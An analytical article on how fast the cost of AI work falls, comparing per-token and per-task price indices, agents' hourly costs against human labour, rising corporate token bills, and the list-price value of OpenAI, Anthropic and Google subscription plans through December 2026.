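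A handful of old benchmarks can thus account for up to half of a measured price decline. This doesn't prove that companies trained on the tests, since models from different years also differ in other ways. Emberson and Roodman's figure may have the same problem. If a similar correction halved their rate on a logarithmic scale, the decline would be about 3.6-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

### Why a 13-fold fall and a 40% fall can both be right

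Judging by the made-up market, a 13-fold fall and a 40% fall are closer than they sound. The table gives the main estimates in the same units.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Price of $100 of AI work after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model, per token | 10-fold | $10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, per test | 5- to 10-fold | $10–20 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 13-fold | $8 |
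| Zhu, hedonic index | All models with known capability, per token | 1.7-fold | $60 |
| Zhu, matched-model index | Each model's own price, per token | 1.1-fold | $93 |

One difference is which models' prices count. Emberson and Roodman follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest option, so a single new model can cut that buyer's cost tenfold overnight. Zhu's index includes every model on sale with enough data, so old models whose prices haven't changed keep it higher. Both can describe the same market accurately, as in the example with three models.

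That explains only part of the gap, though. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price still fell far more slowly than 13-fold a year. The lowest price per token fell 37% a year among models better than the January 2025 median, and 57% a year, or 2.3-fold, among models better than three-quarters of the January 2025 models.

Another difference is that Emberson and Roodman measure the cost per question, which accounts for changes in how many tokens a model uses. Zhu's main index tracks only the price per token. If a new model charges 40% less per token and needs a tenth as many tokens, the cost per question falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of what it was, nearly a 17-fold drop. If it instead needs three times as many tokens, the cost per question rises 80% despite the lower price per token.

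Zhu also tried to build an index per completed task. Three versions, covering different months, gave a 36% annual rise, a 120% rise and a 38% fall, and every uncertainty interval included zero change. The main problem was that Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that figure to earlier months.

The studies also cover different periods and different levels of performance. Emberson and Roodman's data start in 2023 and include scores that models had only just reached, where prices fall fastest. Zhu's main window starts in 2025 and includes seven flat months in 2026. Zhu also cites an OECD index that covers more kinds of AI and fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 59% a year.

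One of Zhu's side results is much closer to the 13-fold figure. It covers 56 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects users to many providers, for which Zhu had 2025 usage data. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold in a year when each model counted equally, and about 21-fold when models were weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, and Zhu used a different version of the index, but the result suggests that prices can fall much faster for the models people choose than for all listed models.

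For someone deciding what to automate, the threshold studies are the better guide to short questions with clear answers, if that person is willing to switch models. Nobody has established how much cheaper long agent tasks get each year, because Gundlach and colleagues' software result is too uncertain and Zhu's per-task result is inconclusive.

Individual comparisons show large cost reductions on harder work. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* also reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, performs as well as the larger Fable 5.1 on many tasks. We can't infer the average rate of decline from these examples, because launches that bring no saving attract less attention.

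### What buyers lose by staying with one model

Companies rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale, so almost all the savings go to people who switch models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such price cut among the proprietary models in their data.

Zhu's matched-model index falls 7% a year, which suggests that someone who chose a model in January 2025 and kept it would have been paying roughly 10% less per token after 18 months. Over about the same period, the lowest cost of reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 725.

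Buyers can sometimes save money by switching providers for the same model. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), a short analysis from the AI research institute MIRI, found that prices for the same model often differed tenfold between providers. Switching mostly helps users of open-weight models, which any company can host.

Switching to a cheaper model takes work, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions and someone has to check that it still does the job. If a task costs $5 a month, a 90% price cut saves $4.50 a month, which won't pay for an afternoon of testing. If it costs $500 a month, the cut saves $450, which almost certainly will. The fastest measured price declines are therefore most useful to heavy users and to people whose tasks are easy to check automatically.

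### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues split the price decline into hardware, competition and everything else. For hardware, they used earlier research which found that the cost of the same computing performance falls 30% a year, a 1.43-fold improvement in performance per dollar. To estimate the effect of competition, they compared open-weight models with other models. Since any company can host an open-weight model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If other models get cheaper faster, shrinking profit margins are a likely reason.

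The table applies this method to their two larger benchmarks. The three factors multiply to give the total.

| Benchmark | Total annual fall | Competition | Hardware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the last column, about threefold a year, to better algorithms, which they define broadly to include anything that reduces the computation needed for a task. The estimate is what remains after accounting for the other two columns, so any errors in those columns also affect it. Its 90% interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8.

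Much of the algorithmic gain comes from getting the same performance out of smaller models, which need less computation per token. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that a one-billion-parameter model could outperform a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, largely because developers had learned to train small models on much more text. Developers also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* lists it among the main causes of the price decline. Distillation also helps explain why a level of performance gets cheaper so soon after a large model first reaches it, since developers can then use that model's outputs to train a cheaper one.

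Other techniques reduce the work a model of a given size has to do. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found that such models made up much of the open-weight cost frontier at medium and high costs, although they also tended to be newer and may have had other advantages. Quantisation stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers, which take less memory and are quicker to move. Better software also reduces the time chips spend waiting for data.

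Competition seems to lower prices most when several companies reach the same level. Among models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues saw a sudden price drop that did not appear among open-weight models alone, which suggests that sellers cut their margins. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. thezvi's *AI #188* reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol that autumn at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as Google's promotional price for Gemini 4 Argon.

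Prices might also fall because investors are covering part of the cost. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, argued that AI companies can sell at a loss in a way makers of other technologies could not, and that adding those losses back to prices would make the curve much flatter.

Subsidies could explain part of the decline, but they would have to be enormous to explain most of it. Suppose that companies charged the full cost of running their models in 2023 and only a tenth of it three years later. If prices fell 13-fold a year, they would have fallen about 2,200-fold over that time. The cost of running the models would still have fallen about 220-fold, or 6-fold a year.

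The limited evidence on margins also suggests that list prices aren't heavily subsidized. MIRI estimated in March 2025 that many proprietary models sold for well above what they cost to run. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had driven the earlier price declines. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs still fell more than 4-fold a year among the best-value open-weight models, where hosting companies can't rely on a monopoly to recover their losses later. Companies could still be losing money once research and training are included, and these studies leave out subscriptions, which may be more heavily subsidized.

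The causes also differ in how long they can last. A subsidy ends when investors stop paying, and margins can't stay below zero for long. Appenzeller was unsure how much further quantisation could go. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers makes a model four times smaller, and another fourfold reduction would leave one bit per parameter. If hardware gains alone continued at their current rate, a task would take about seven years to become 13 times cheaper.

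## Why the most capable work stays expensive

A level of performance starts getting cheaper only after some model has reached it, and the best performance available has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed score gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. They also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The range is wide partly because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

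The cost of setting a new record can rise even as computation gets cheaper, because a new record often takes far more computation than the old one. For example, if computation gets 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. OpenAI's o3 is an extreme case. At its high setting, it cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

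Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending. They measured how fast the scores of the best-value models rose, then repeated the calculation with cost held constant. By their figures for GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% after a year if spending grew as usual, but only to 66% if it stayed flat. Higher spending mattered less on the other two benchmarks, where holding cost constant slowed progress by 15–20%.

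Price trends for a fixed score also leave out anything that no earlier model could do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes in a review of capability metrics that new models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Those scores have no earlier price to compare with.

### Time horizon and hourly cost

For agents, the best available performance often means completing longer tasks. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. METR runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds the task length where it crosses 50%.

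Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can score.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. A news report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the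 doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

An agent's hourly cost is what it costs to attempt a task, divided by the hours a skilled person would need for that task. If an agent spends $10 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $5, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If the longest task agents can feasibly do becomes ten times longer and the hourly cost stays the same, an attempt at that task costs ten times as much, but so does hiring a person to do it. If the hourly cost also rises, agents lose some of their price advantage.

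### Ord's estimates

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to find out whether hourly costs were rising. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money spent per task. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR runs models until more spending stops helping, and it had gone much further past that point with some models than with others.

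Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. If a task of *H* hours costs *C* dollars at an hourly cost of *r*, then *C* = *r* × *H*, which gives

log *H* = log *C* − log *r*

This is a line with a slope of 1, and a lower hourly cost moves it to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that still touched the model's curve. He called the point of contact the "sweet spot", because the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10% before the sweet spot and by less than 10% after it. Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

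The table gives his main figures. The last column multiplies the hourly cost by the task length.

| Model and point on its curve | Hourly cost | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 | |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5-hour tasks (its full horizon) | $350 | $525 |
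| Human software engineer | $120 | |

At their most cost-effective, all the agents cost less than a person, but this advantage shrank or disappeared near the limits of their abilities. For GPT-5, a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. On tasks at its full time horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as a person and still failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs at the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend shows what agents can do when cost is not a constraint, and affordable agents will keep falling further behind it.

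Ord had several doubts about the data. The sample was small, and he hadn't plotted hourly cost against release date or calculated a trend line. Some curves also jumped at the end because a few models didn't submit an answer until the last moment, which made their plateaus hard to locate. He was most concerned about the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models, which METR seemed to have estimated from the cost of the older o1. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. At a third of the estimated price, o3 would have cost about $117 an hour at its full horizon, roughly the same as a person.

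### Objections to Ord's conclusion

Ord's hourly costs may also be too high because of how METR drew the chart. Each point shows the horizon under a given spending limit per task, counting unfinished runs as failures. Ord's method divides that limit by the horizon, but a typical task may cost much less than the limit. Suppose an agent usually finishes two-hour tasks for $2, but can solve some eight-hour tasks only if it can spend $40. Those extra successes raise the fitted curve and bring the horizon up to two hours. The method then divides $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour, although two-hour tasks cost about $1 an hour. The error is probably largest near the plateau, where Ord found his highest figures.

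Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, that agents may cost more simply because they do bigger jobs. Suppose one model costs $6 to run on a one-hour task and its successor costs $60 on a ten-hour task. The bill is ten times higher, but both models cost 5% of what a person would at $120 an hour. Spending becomes unsustainable only if that percentage keeps rising. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 had come from models doing longer tasks at a similar percentage of human cost, but it illustrated the argument with invented data and didn't measure the trend.

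Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a record score rose while the benchmark questions stayed the same, so longer tasks can't explain the increase. But running a model on a GPQA question costs cents, so even after a severalfold increase the model can still be far cheaper than an expert. Ord's concern applies mainly to long tasks, where the cost of running an agent can approach a person's pay.

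In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain replies that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis doesn't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. He very roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If it cost $50,000 to have the first capable agent rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model, a 10-fold yearly fall would bring the price down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

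He supports this with an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. That is about a ninefold drop in tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

At Denain's rates of price decline, o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to below a person's $120 within six to eight months. But those rates come mostly from short questions, and long agent tasks may not get cheaper as fast. Denain warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Some abilities may also need a model above a certain size, which would slow the fall in prices.

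Ord and Denain are largely describing different buyers. A buyer with a task that stays the same can wait for the price to fall, but one who always wants the longest or hardest task that agents can do will keep paying launch prices. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, calls this "model-year" pricing because old abilities get cheaper while the newest ones stay expensive.

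### Newer cost data

In July 2026, METR (2026) published cost data using a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person make the same amount of progress on a problem. The person is the better buy only above that budget.

METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR concluded that people need about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, based on two contributors' estimates of their own time and an AI model's estimates for the other entries. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and computer time and had them work alone, starting from the record set in March 2026.

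GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best result was a speedup of about 1.5%, from Claude Opus 4.8. The same speedup would cost roughly $3,750 in human labour, so if the agent spent its whole $10,000 budget, it cost 2.7 times as much as a person would have.

These results depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, as METR's figures for the two best models show:

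| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's setup also made the agents look expensive. They had constant access to 32 GPUs (the chips used to train models), and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a better setup would cut costs but wouldn't increase the final speedup much. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes worked only for the contest's exact target.

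The data support Ord's point that agents are cheap for small amounts of progress and poor value for large ones. They don't support the idea that newer agents are becoming less competitive with people, since Opus 4.1 didn't beat a person at any budget, while Opus 4.8 did at budgets up to about $3,300.

Ord's question is still open, though. METR tested agents working alone on one optimisation problem, and it didn't calculate hourly costs for tasks of different lengths. The models it tested are also old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were missing, and their makers have since replaced those too. There is good evidence that an agent's hourly cost climbs steeply as the agent nears the limit of its ability, but only weak evidence on whether the cost at that limit rises from one generation to the next.

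### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

Total bills can rise even when every task gets cheaper, because people use more when prices fall. Economists call this a rebound effect. When use grows so much that total consumption or spending rises, it is often called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Suppose a person pays by the token, and the price per token falls tenfold in a year. They switch from chat to agents for some work, so their average task uses four times as many tokens. They also find five times as many tasks worth automating.

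| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Tokens per task | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| Cost per task | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Tasks per month | 100 | 500 |
| Tokens per month | 40 million | 800 million |
| Monthly bill | $200 | $400 |

Token use rises twentyfold (five times as many tasks, each using four times as many tokens) while the price per token falls tenfold, so the bill doubles. The person gets five times as much done for twice the money, and is worse off only if the extra tasks are worth less than they cost.

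Real token use has grown even faster than in this example. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reported in September that paid token use on OpenRouter had risen 25-fold in a year and doubled in the past month. Spending there would have roughly doubled over the year if the average price per token had fallen 13-fold, and risen 15-fold if the price had fallen 40%. Lower prices didn't cause all of the growth in token use. Models also became more useful, and some customers may have moved to OpenRouter from other sellers.

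Much of the growth was in cheap models. GPT-5.6 Luna was OpenRouter's most popular model that month, with close to 12 trillion tokens, while the larger GPT-5.6 Sol had 1.8 trillion. These figures probably understate the use of expensive models, because many customers buy those directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

An expensive model can still be worth buying when failures are costly. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on Artificial Analysis's index at $3.69 per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 at $0.58. If Fable succeeded on 99% of a job's tasks and Flash on 90%, Fable would cost $311 more over 100 tasks and avoid nine failures, so it would be the better choice if each failure cost more than about $35. Semafor reported in June that fast-moving companies were willing to pay for an edge of 10–20%, partly because the software that runs agents tends to work better with the best models.

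### Company budgets in 2026

Several companies' AI spending grew much faster than planned. Tom's Hardware reported that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in a few months, and that an unnamed company had spent half a billion dollars on tokens in a few weeks. Big Technology's *The Token Reckoning is Here and It's Not What You Think* (2026) reported that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found the spending hard to justify because it hadn't led directly to higher productivity.

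The rebound effect was only one reason for the overruns. Sellers had moved business customers to per-token billing earlier in the year, so heavy use began to raise their bills. Some companies had also ranked employees by how many tokens they used, which rewarded waste.

EntelligenceAI, a start-up, estimated that only 18 cents of every dollar companies spent on AI went into shipped products. The rest went on fixing bugs, rewriting code and reviewing it. Big Technology treats the estimate as a rough indication at best. The other 82 cents were also not all waste, because programmers spent much of their time on fixes and reviews before they had AI.

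Spending is especially high where people have the best models and plenty of work for them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $11,000 to $23,000. These amounts are at list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay for its own models. Over 250 working days, the median would come to $600,000, twice the $300,000 that METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. At the median rate, someone paying list prices would spend $100 in about 20 minutes of an eight-hour day.

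## What a flat monthly subscription buys

Few individuals who run agents all day pay list prices. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) describe subscriptions as still the main way consumers and small businesses pay for AI. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm that has repeatedly measured how much use the plans include. A $200 plan can include thousands of dollars' worth of tokens at list price. Companies can afford to offer this only if most subscribers use a small part of their allowance.

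### How the allowance works

A usage allowance works like a stock of credits. Each model uses credits at its own rates, which differ for input, cached input and output and don't closely follow list prices. The subscriber sees only meters that run from 0 to 100%, usually one for a five-hour window and another for a seven-day window, and sometimes a third for an expensive model such as Fable. When a meter reaches 100%, the subscriber has to wait for it to reset, move to a larger plan or, where the company allows it, buy extra credits.

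Companies rarely publish the size of the allowance and instead describe a large plan as a multiple of a small one. Even these multiples can be misleading. OpenAI's price page in April 2026 offered "5x or 20x" the use of its $20 Plus plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits* reported that 5x was the normal figure for the $100 plan, but that 20x for the $200 plan included a temporary doubling.

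According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Fast mode uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, so a subscriber who always uses it gets 40% as much work from the same plan.

### The June 2026 test

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm ran long programming tasks on each plan until it hit the weekly limit, then priced the tokens at API rates, according to Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work*. TechSpot reports that a month of full use yielded up to $14,000 of tokens on OpenAI's $200 plan and up to about $8,000 on Anthropic's. The 50-step agent run described earlier costs about $2.60 with caching, so $14,000 would pay for about 180 such runs a day for a month.

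SemiAnalysis also estimated the utilisation, or share of the allowance used, at which each plan stops making money. The calculation needs the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after paying to run the model:

break-even utilisation = monthly fee / (allowance at list price × (1 − gross margin))

At a gross margin of 75%, running the models costs a quarter of the list price. Full use of OpenAI's $200 plan, which comes to $14,000 at list price, then costs the company $14,000 × 0.25 = $3,500, and the fee covers 200/3,500 = 5.7% of that cost. Anthropic's $200 fee covers 200/2,000 = 10%. The table includes the smaller plans, whose allowances are calculated backwards from the break-even figures TechSpot reports.

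| Plan in June 2026 | Monthly fee | Allowance at list price | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | about $3,500 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% |
| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | 20% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | about $2,000 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% |

At both companies, the $200 plan had four times the allowance of the $100 plan. The most generous plans were therefore the most likely to attract people who run agents all day.

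The break-even figure applies to the average subscriber. Suppose 100 people buy the $200 ChatGPT plan. Ninety-five use 1% of their allowance and cost OpenAI $35 each, while five use 90% and cost $3,150 each. OpenAI collects $20,000 and spends $19,075, so it makes a small profit even though five people account for 83% of the cost. If one of the light users also starts running agents all day, the cost rises to $22,190 and OpenAI loses money on the group.

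Account sharing upsets this balance because several people can use up an allowance that one person would leave mostly unused. *Les abonnements à Claude d'Anthropic offrent une valeur 5 fois supérieure* reports that a secondary market now resells tokens from shared accounts in several parts of the world. OpenAI's terms prohibit sharing login details and reselling access.

### Are subscriptions subsidised?

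The $14,000 is what the tokens would cost a developer, not what they cost OpenAI, and the two can be far apart. In July, 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, reported that SemiAnalysis analysts put the gross margin on API sales at 85% or more. The break-even point moves a lot with this assumption:

| Gross margin on list prices | OpenAI's $200 plan | Anthropic's $200 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 9.5% | 16.7% |
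| 75% | 5.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 5% |
| 0% | 1.4% | 2.5% |

A lower margin means each token costs the company more to produce, so it can give away fewer. The bottom row also fits a company that makes a healthy margin but has run out of chips. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that when computing power is scarce, each token a subscriber uses is one the company can't sell at list price, so it costs the company that full price in lost sales.

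Neither company publishes average utilisation, so it is harder to tell whether real subscribers stay below these thresholds. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of the computing power it uses to run models. For every $100 of revenue, subscribers pay $10 for 40% of the computing, and everyone else pays $90 for the other 60%. At the rate everyone else pays, the subscribers' share would sell for $60, which suggests that subscribers get roughly $6 of use for each dollar they pay.

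Serving that use would cost Anthropic $15 at a 75% margin and $9 at an 85% margin. Subscriptions would lose money in the first case, make a little in the second, and break even at a margin of about 83%. The estimate could be off in either direction. Subscriptions may sometimes take less than 40% of the computing, in which case they would do better than estimated. Some of the rest may go to free users, in which case API customers pay for less of the computing than the calculation assumes and the subscribers' discount is larger.

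Heavy users clearly get a large discount from list prices, but it's much less clear that subscriptions as a whole lose money. Megalaa and colleagues call the plans highly subsidised and treat the subsidy as a marketing cost. They think OpenAI helped cause a recent surge in Codex use by repeatedly resetting subscribers' usage meters early. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of Skydive, sees the plans as a way to get employees used to tools they will later bring to work, where their employers pay API prices.

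PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving customers and that private credit is funding the difference. If that were true of every company, it would be hard to reconcile with an 85% margin, but the cheapest seller and the most profitable one may have different costs.

Falling costs could make some of the subsidy unnecessary. According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis thinks models as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best in the first half of 2026, could eventually be sold at a profit for around $20 a month. Companies might increasingly sell the newest models by the token.

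### The October 2026 retest

SemiAnalysis published a second, finer-grained test on 5 October. Megalaa and colleagues sent each model repeated requests that used almost entirely one type of token, then checked how far the meter moved. If 10 million output tokens moved the weekly meter by 5 percentage points, for instance, the plan would include 200 million output tokens a week. With a rate for each type of token, they could work out what a plan was worth for any mix, including the one agents typically use.

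Parekh reports that Anthropic's plans included about five times as much use of Opus 5.5 as OpenAI's plans did of GPT-6.1 Sol, measured at list prices. The two companies were close only on their most expensive models. A $200 plan included about $2,485 of Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, or $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI.

This was partly because OpenAI had just halved the allowance on its $200 plan for new subscribers. That alone would have reduced June's $14,000 to $7,000, slightly below Anthropic's $8,000, so it can't explain a fivefold gap. The gap also appeared on plans whose allowances OpenAI hadn't cut. OpenAI had also lowered the price of Sol without raising its plans' token limits, so the same allowance was worth fewer dollars. Anthropic lowered its price too when it launched Opus 5.5, but it raised token limits by about 20% on Max and 50% on Pro, which offset part of the loss in dollar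 value.

Sol's price cut shows a weakness in valuing plans at list price. If a plan includes a billion tokens and their average price falls from $1 to 50 cents per million, the plan's list-price value drops from $1,000 to $500, but the subscriber can do as much work as before. Counting tokens avoids this problem, and Anthropic still came out ahead, with 2.9 billion tokens a month in the $20 Claude plan and 1 billion in the $20 ChatGPT plan. The lead is about three times in tokens but nearly six times in dollars because Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol.

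OpenAI's plans may have been worth less than the June figures even before the cut. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) measured 27 weekly Codex windows and found that a week of full use on Plus had been worth a median of $67 since August. That is about $290 a month, against the $700 implied by the June test. FinOps LLM sells audits of AI spending, and its figure reflects a different mix of work from the June test. It also projected $1,340 a week, or about $5,800 a month, for the old $200 plan by multiplying the Plus figure by 20, without testing the larger plan.

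### How companies have limited heavy use

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's $200 plan, launched in December 2024, included unlimited access to the company's most powerful models. Offering unlimited access was less risky for the company when people mostly used the models by chatting, because a person can type only so many questions in a day, whereas an agent can work all night.

When Anthropic launched its $100 and $200 plans in April 2025, it limited subscribers to 50 five-hour sessions a month, or at most about a third of the hours in a month, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic unveils new $200/month plan in the tails of OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro*. One subscriber complained that three short messages spread over a day would use up three sessions. Later in 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits. A five-hour limit slows an agent down, but the agent can start again in the next window, so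 only a longer limit caps its total use.

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their subscriptions to run third-party agent tools such as OpenClaw. People could still use these tools with Claude, but they had to pay by the token. Anthropic made the change because the tools strained its computing and engineering resources, according to Schmalbach's *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried*.

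Anthropic then announced that from 15 June, automated use would draw on a separate monthly credit and, once that ran out, cost about as much as using the API. The credit would cover third-party apps, programs built with Anthropic's agent software, and commands that send Claude a prompt from a script. A person typing into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would still use the normal allowance.

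This rule separates use by people from use by scripts. That is a sensible way to find the heaviest users, but it also affects some light ones, since, as Schmalbach objected, developers also use such commands for small one-off jobs. An announcement like this may also not be final, because Megalaa and colleagues report that Anthropic has repeatedly withdrawn planned cuts to its subscriptions after public criticism.

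Other sellers have moved towards charging per token. GitHub did so with Copilot, its programming assistant. Anthropic has also done this for its most expensive models. Parekh notes that when Fable 5 launched at double the price of Opus, subscribers could use it for only two weeks before they had to pay separately.

In September, OpenAI also restricted its $200 plan, which it had described in April as suitable for running demanding work continuously, even across parallel projects, as quoted in *Introducing New $100/month Pro Tier*, a thread on its forum. It paused new sign-ups for the plan on 10 September. *A new renaissance of creativity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 September OpenAI announced it would halve the plan's allowance for Codex and Work, its agent for office tasks, and launched a $500 plan with a faster mode called Ultrafast.

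Clubic's *OpenAI renonce à réduire l'usage de ChatGPT Pro* reports that the $200 plan would include 10 times the Plus allowance from 30 October, down from 20 times. Existing subscribers would keep the old limit until then and receive a one-off credit worth $2,500, expiring at the end of the year. According to Parekh, the new $500 plan offered only about 21% more use of Astra than the old $200 plan. Anyone who wanted to keep running agents at the old level would have had to pay two and a half times as much.

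The cut never reached existing subscribers. OpenAI cancelled it on 29 October after complaints and announced that it was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). On the $200 plan, the doubling applied only to people who had joined at the lower limit, which brought them level with everyone else on that plan. The October retest was therefore out of date in under four weeks.

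### The plans in December 2026

OpenAI's plans also lost value on 26 November, when the company fixed an error that had undercounted subscribers' use of GPT-6.2 since the model's launch. IT之家's *SemiAnalysis：Claude 和谷歌 AI Ultra 最高订阅额度价值均超 1 万美元，为 ChatGPT 五倍以上* reports that the correction lowered the $200 plan's monthly value from $5,980 to $4,484 on GPT-6.2 Sol and from $5,998 to $3,538 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

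The same report gives SemiAnalysis's figures for 3 December, which assume the subscriber uses the whole allowance every week on typical agent work. The last column applies the 75% gross margin from the June test. For Fable 5.2, it shows the share of the Fable allowance, since Anthropic lets subscribers use at most half of their total weekly allowance on that model.

| $200 plan and model | Allowance at list price | Multiple of the fee | Break-even utilisation |
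|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Ultra, Opus 5.5 | $11,726 | 58.6 | 6.8% |
| Google AI Ultra (20x), Gemini 4 Neon | $10,436 | 52.2 | 7.7% |
| ChatGPT Pro 200, GPT-6.2 Sol | $4,484 | 22.4 | 17.8% |
| ChatGPT Pro 200, GPT-6.2 Astra | $3,538 | 17.7 | 22.6% |
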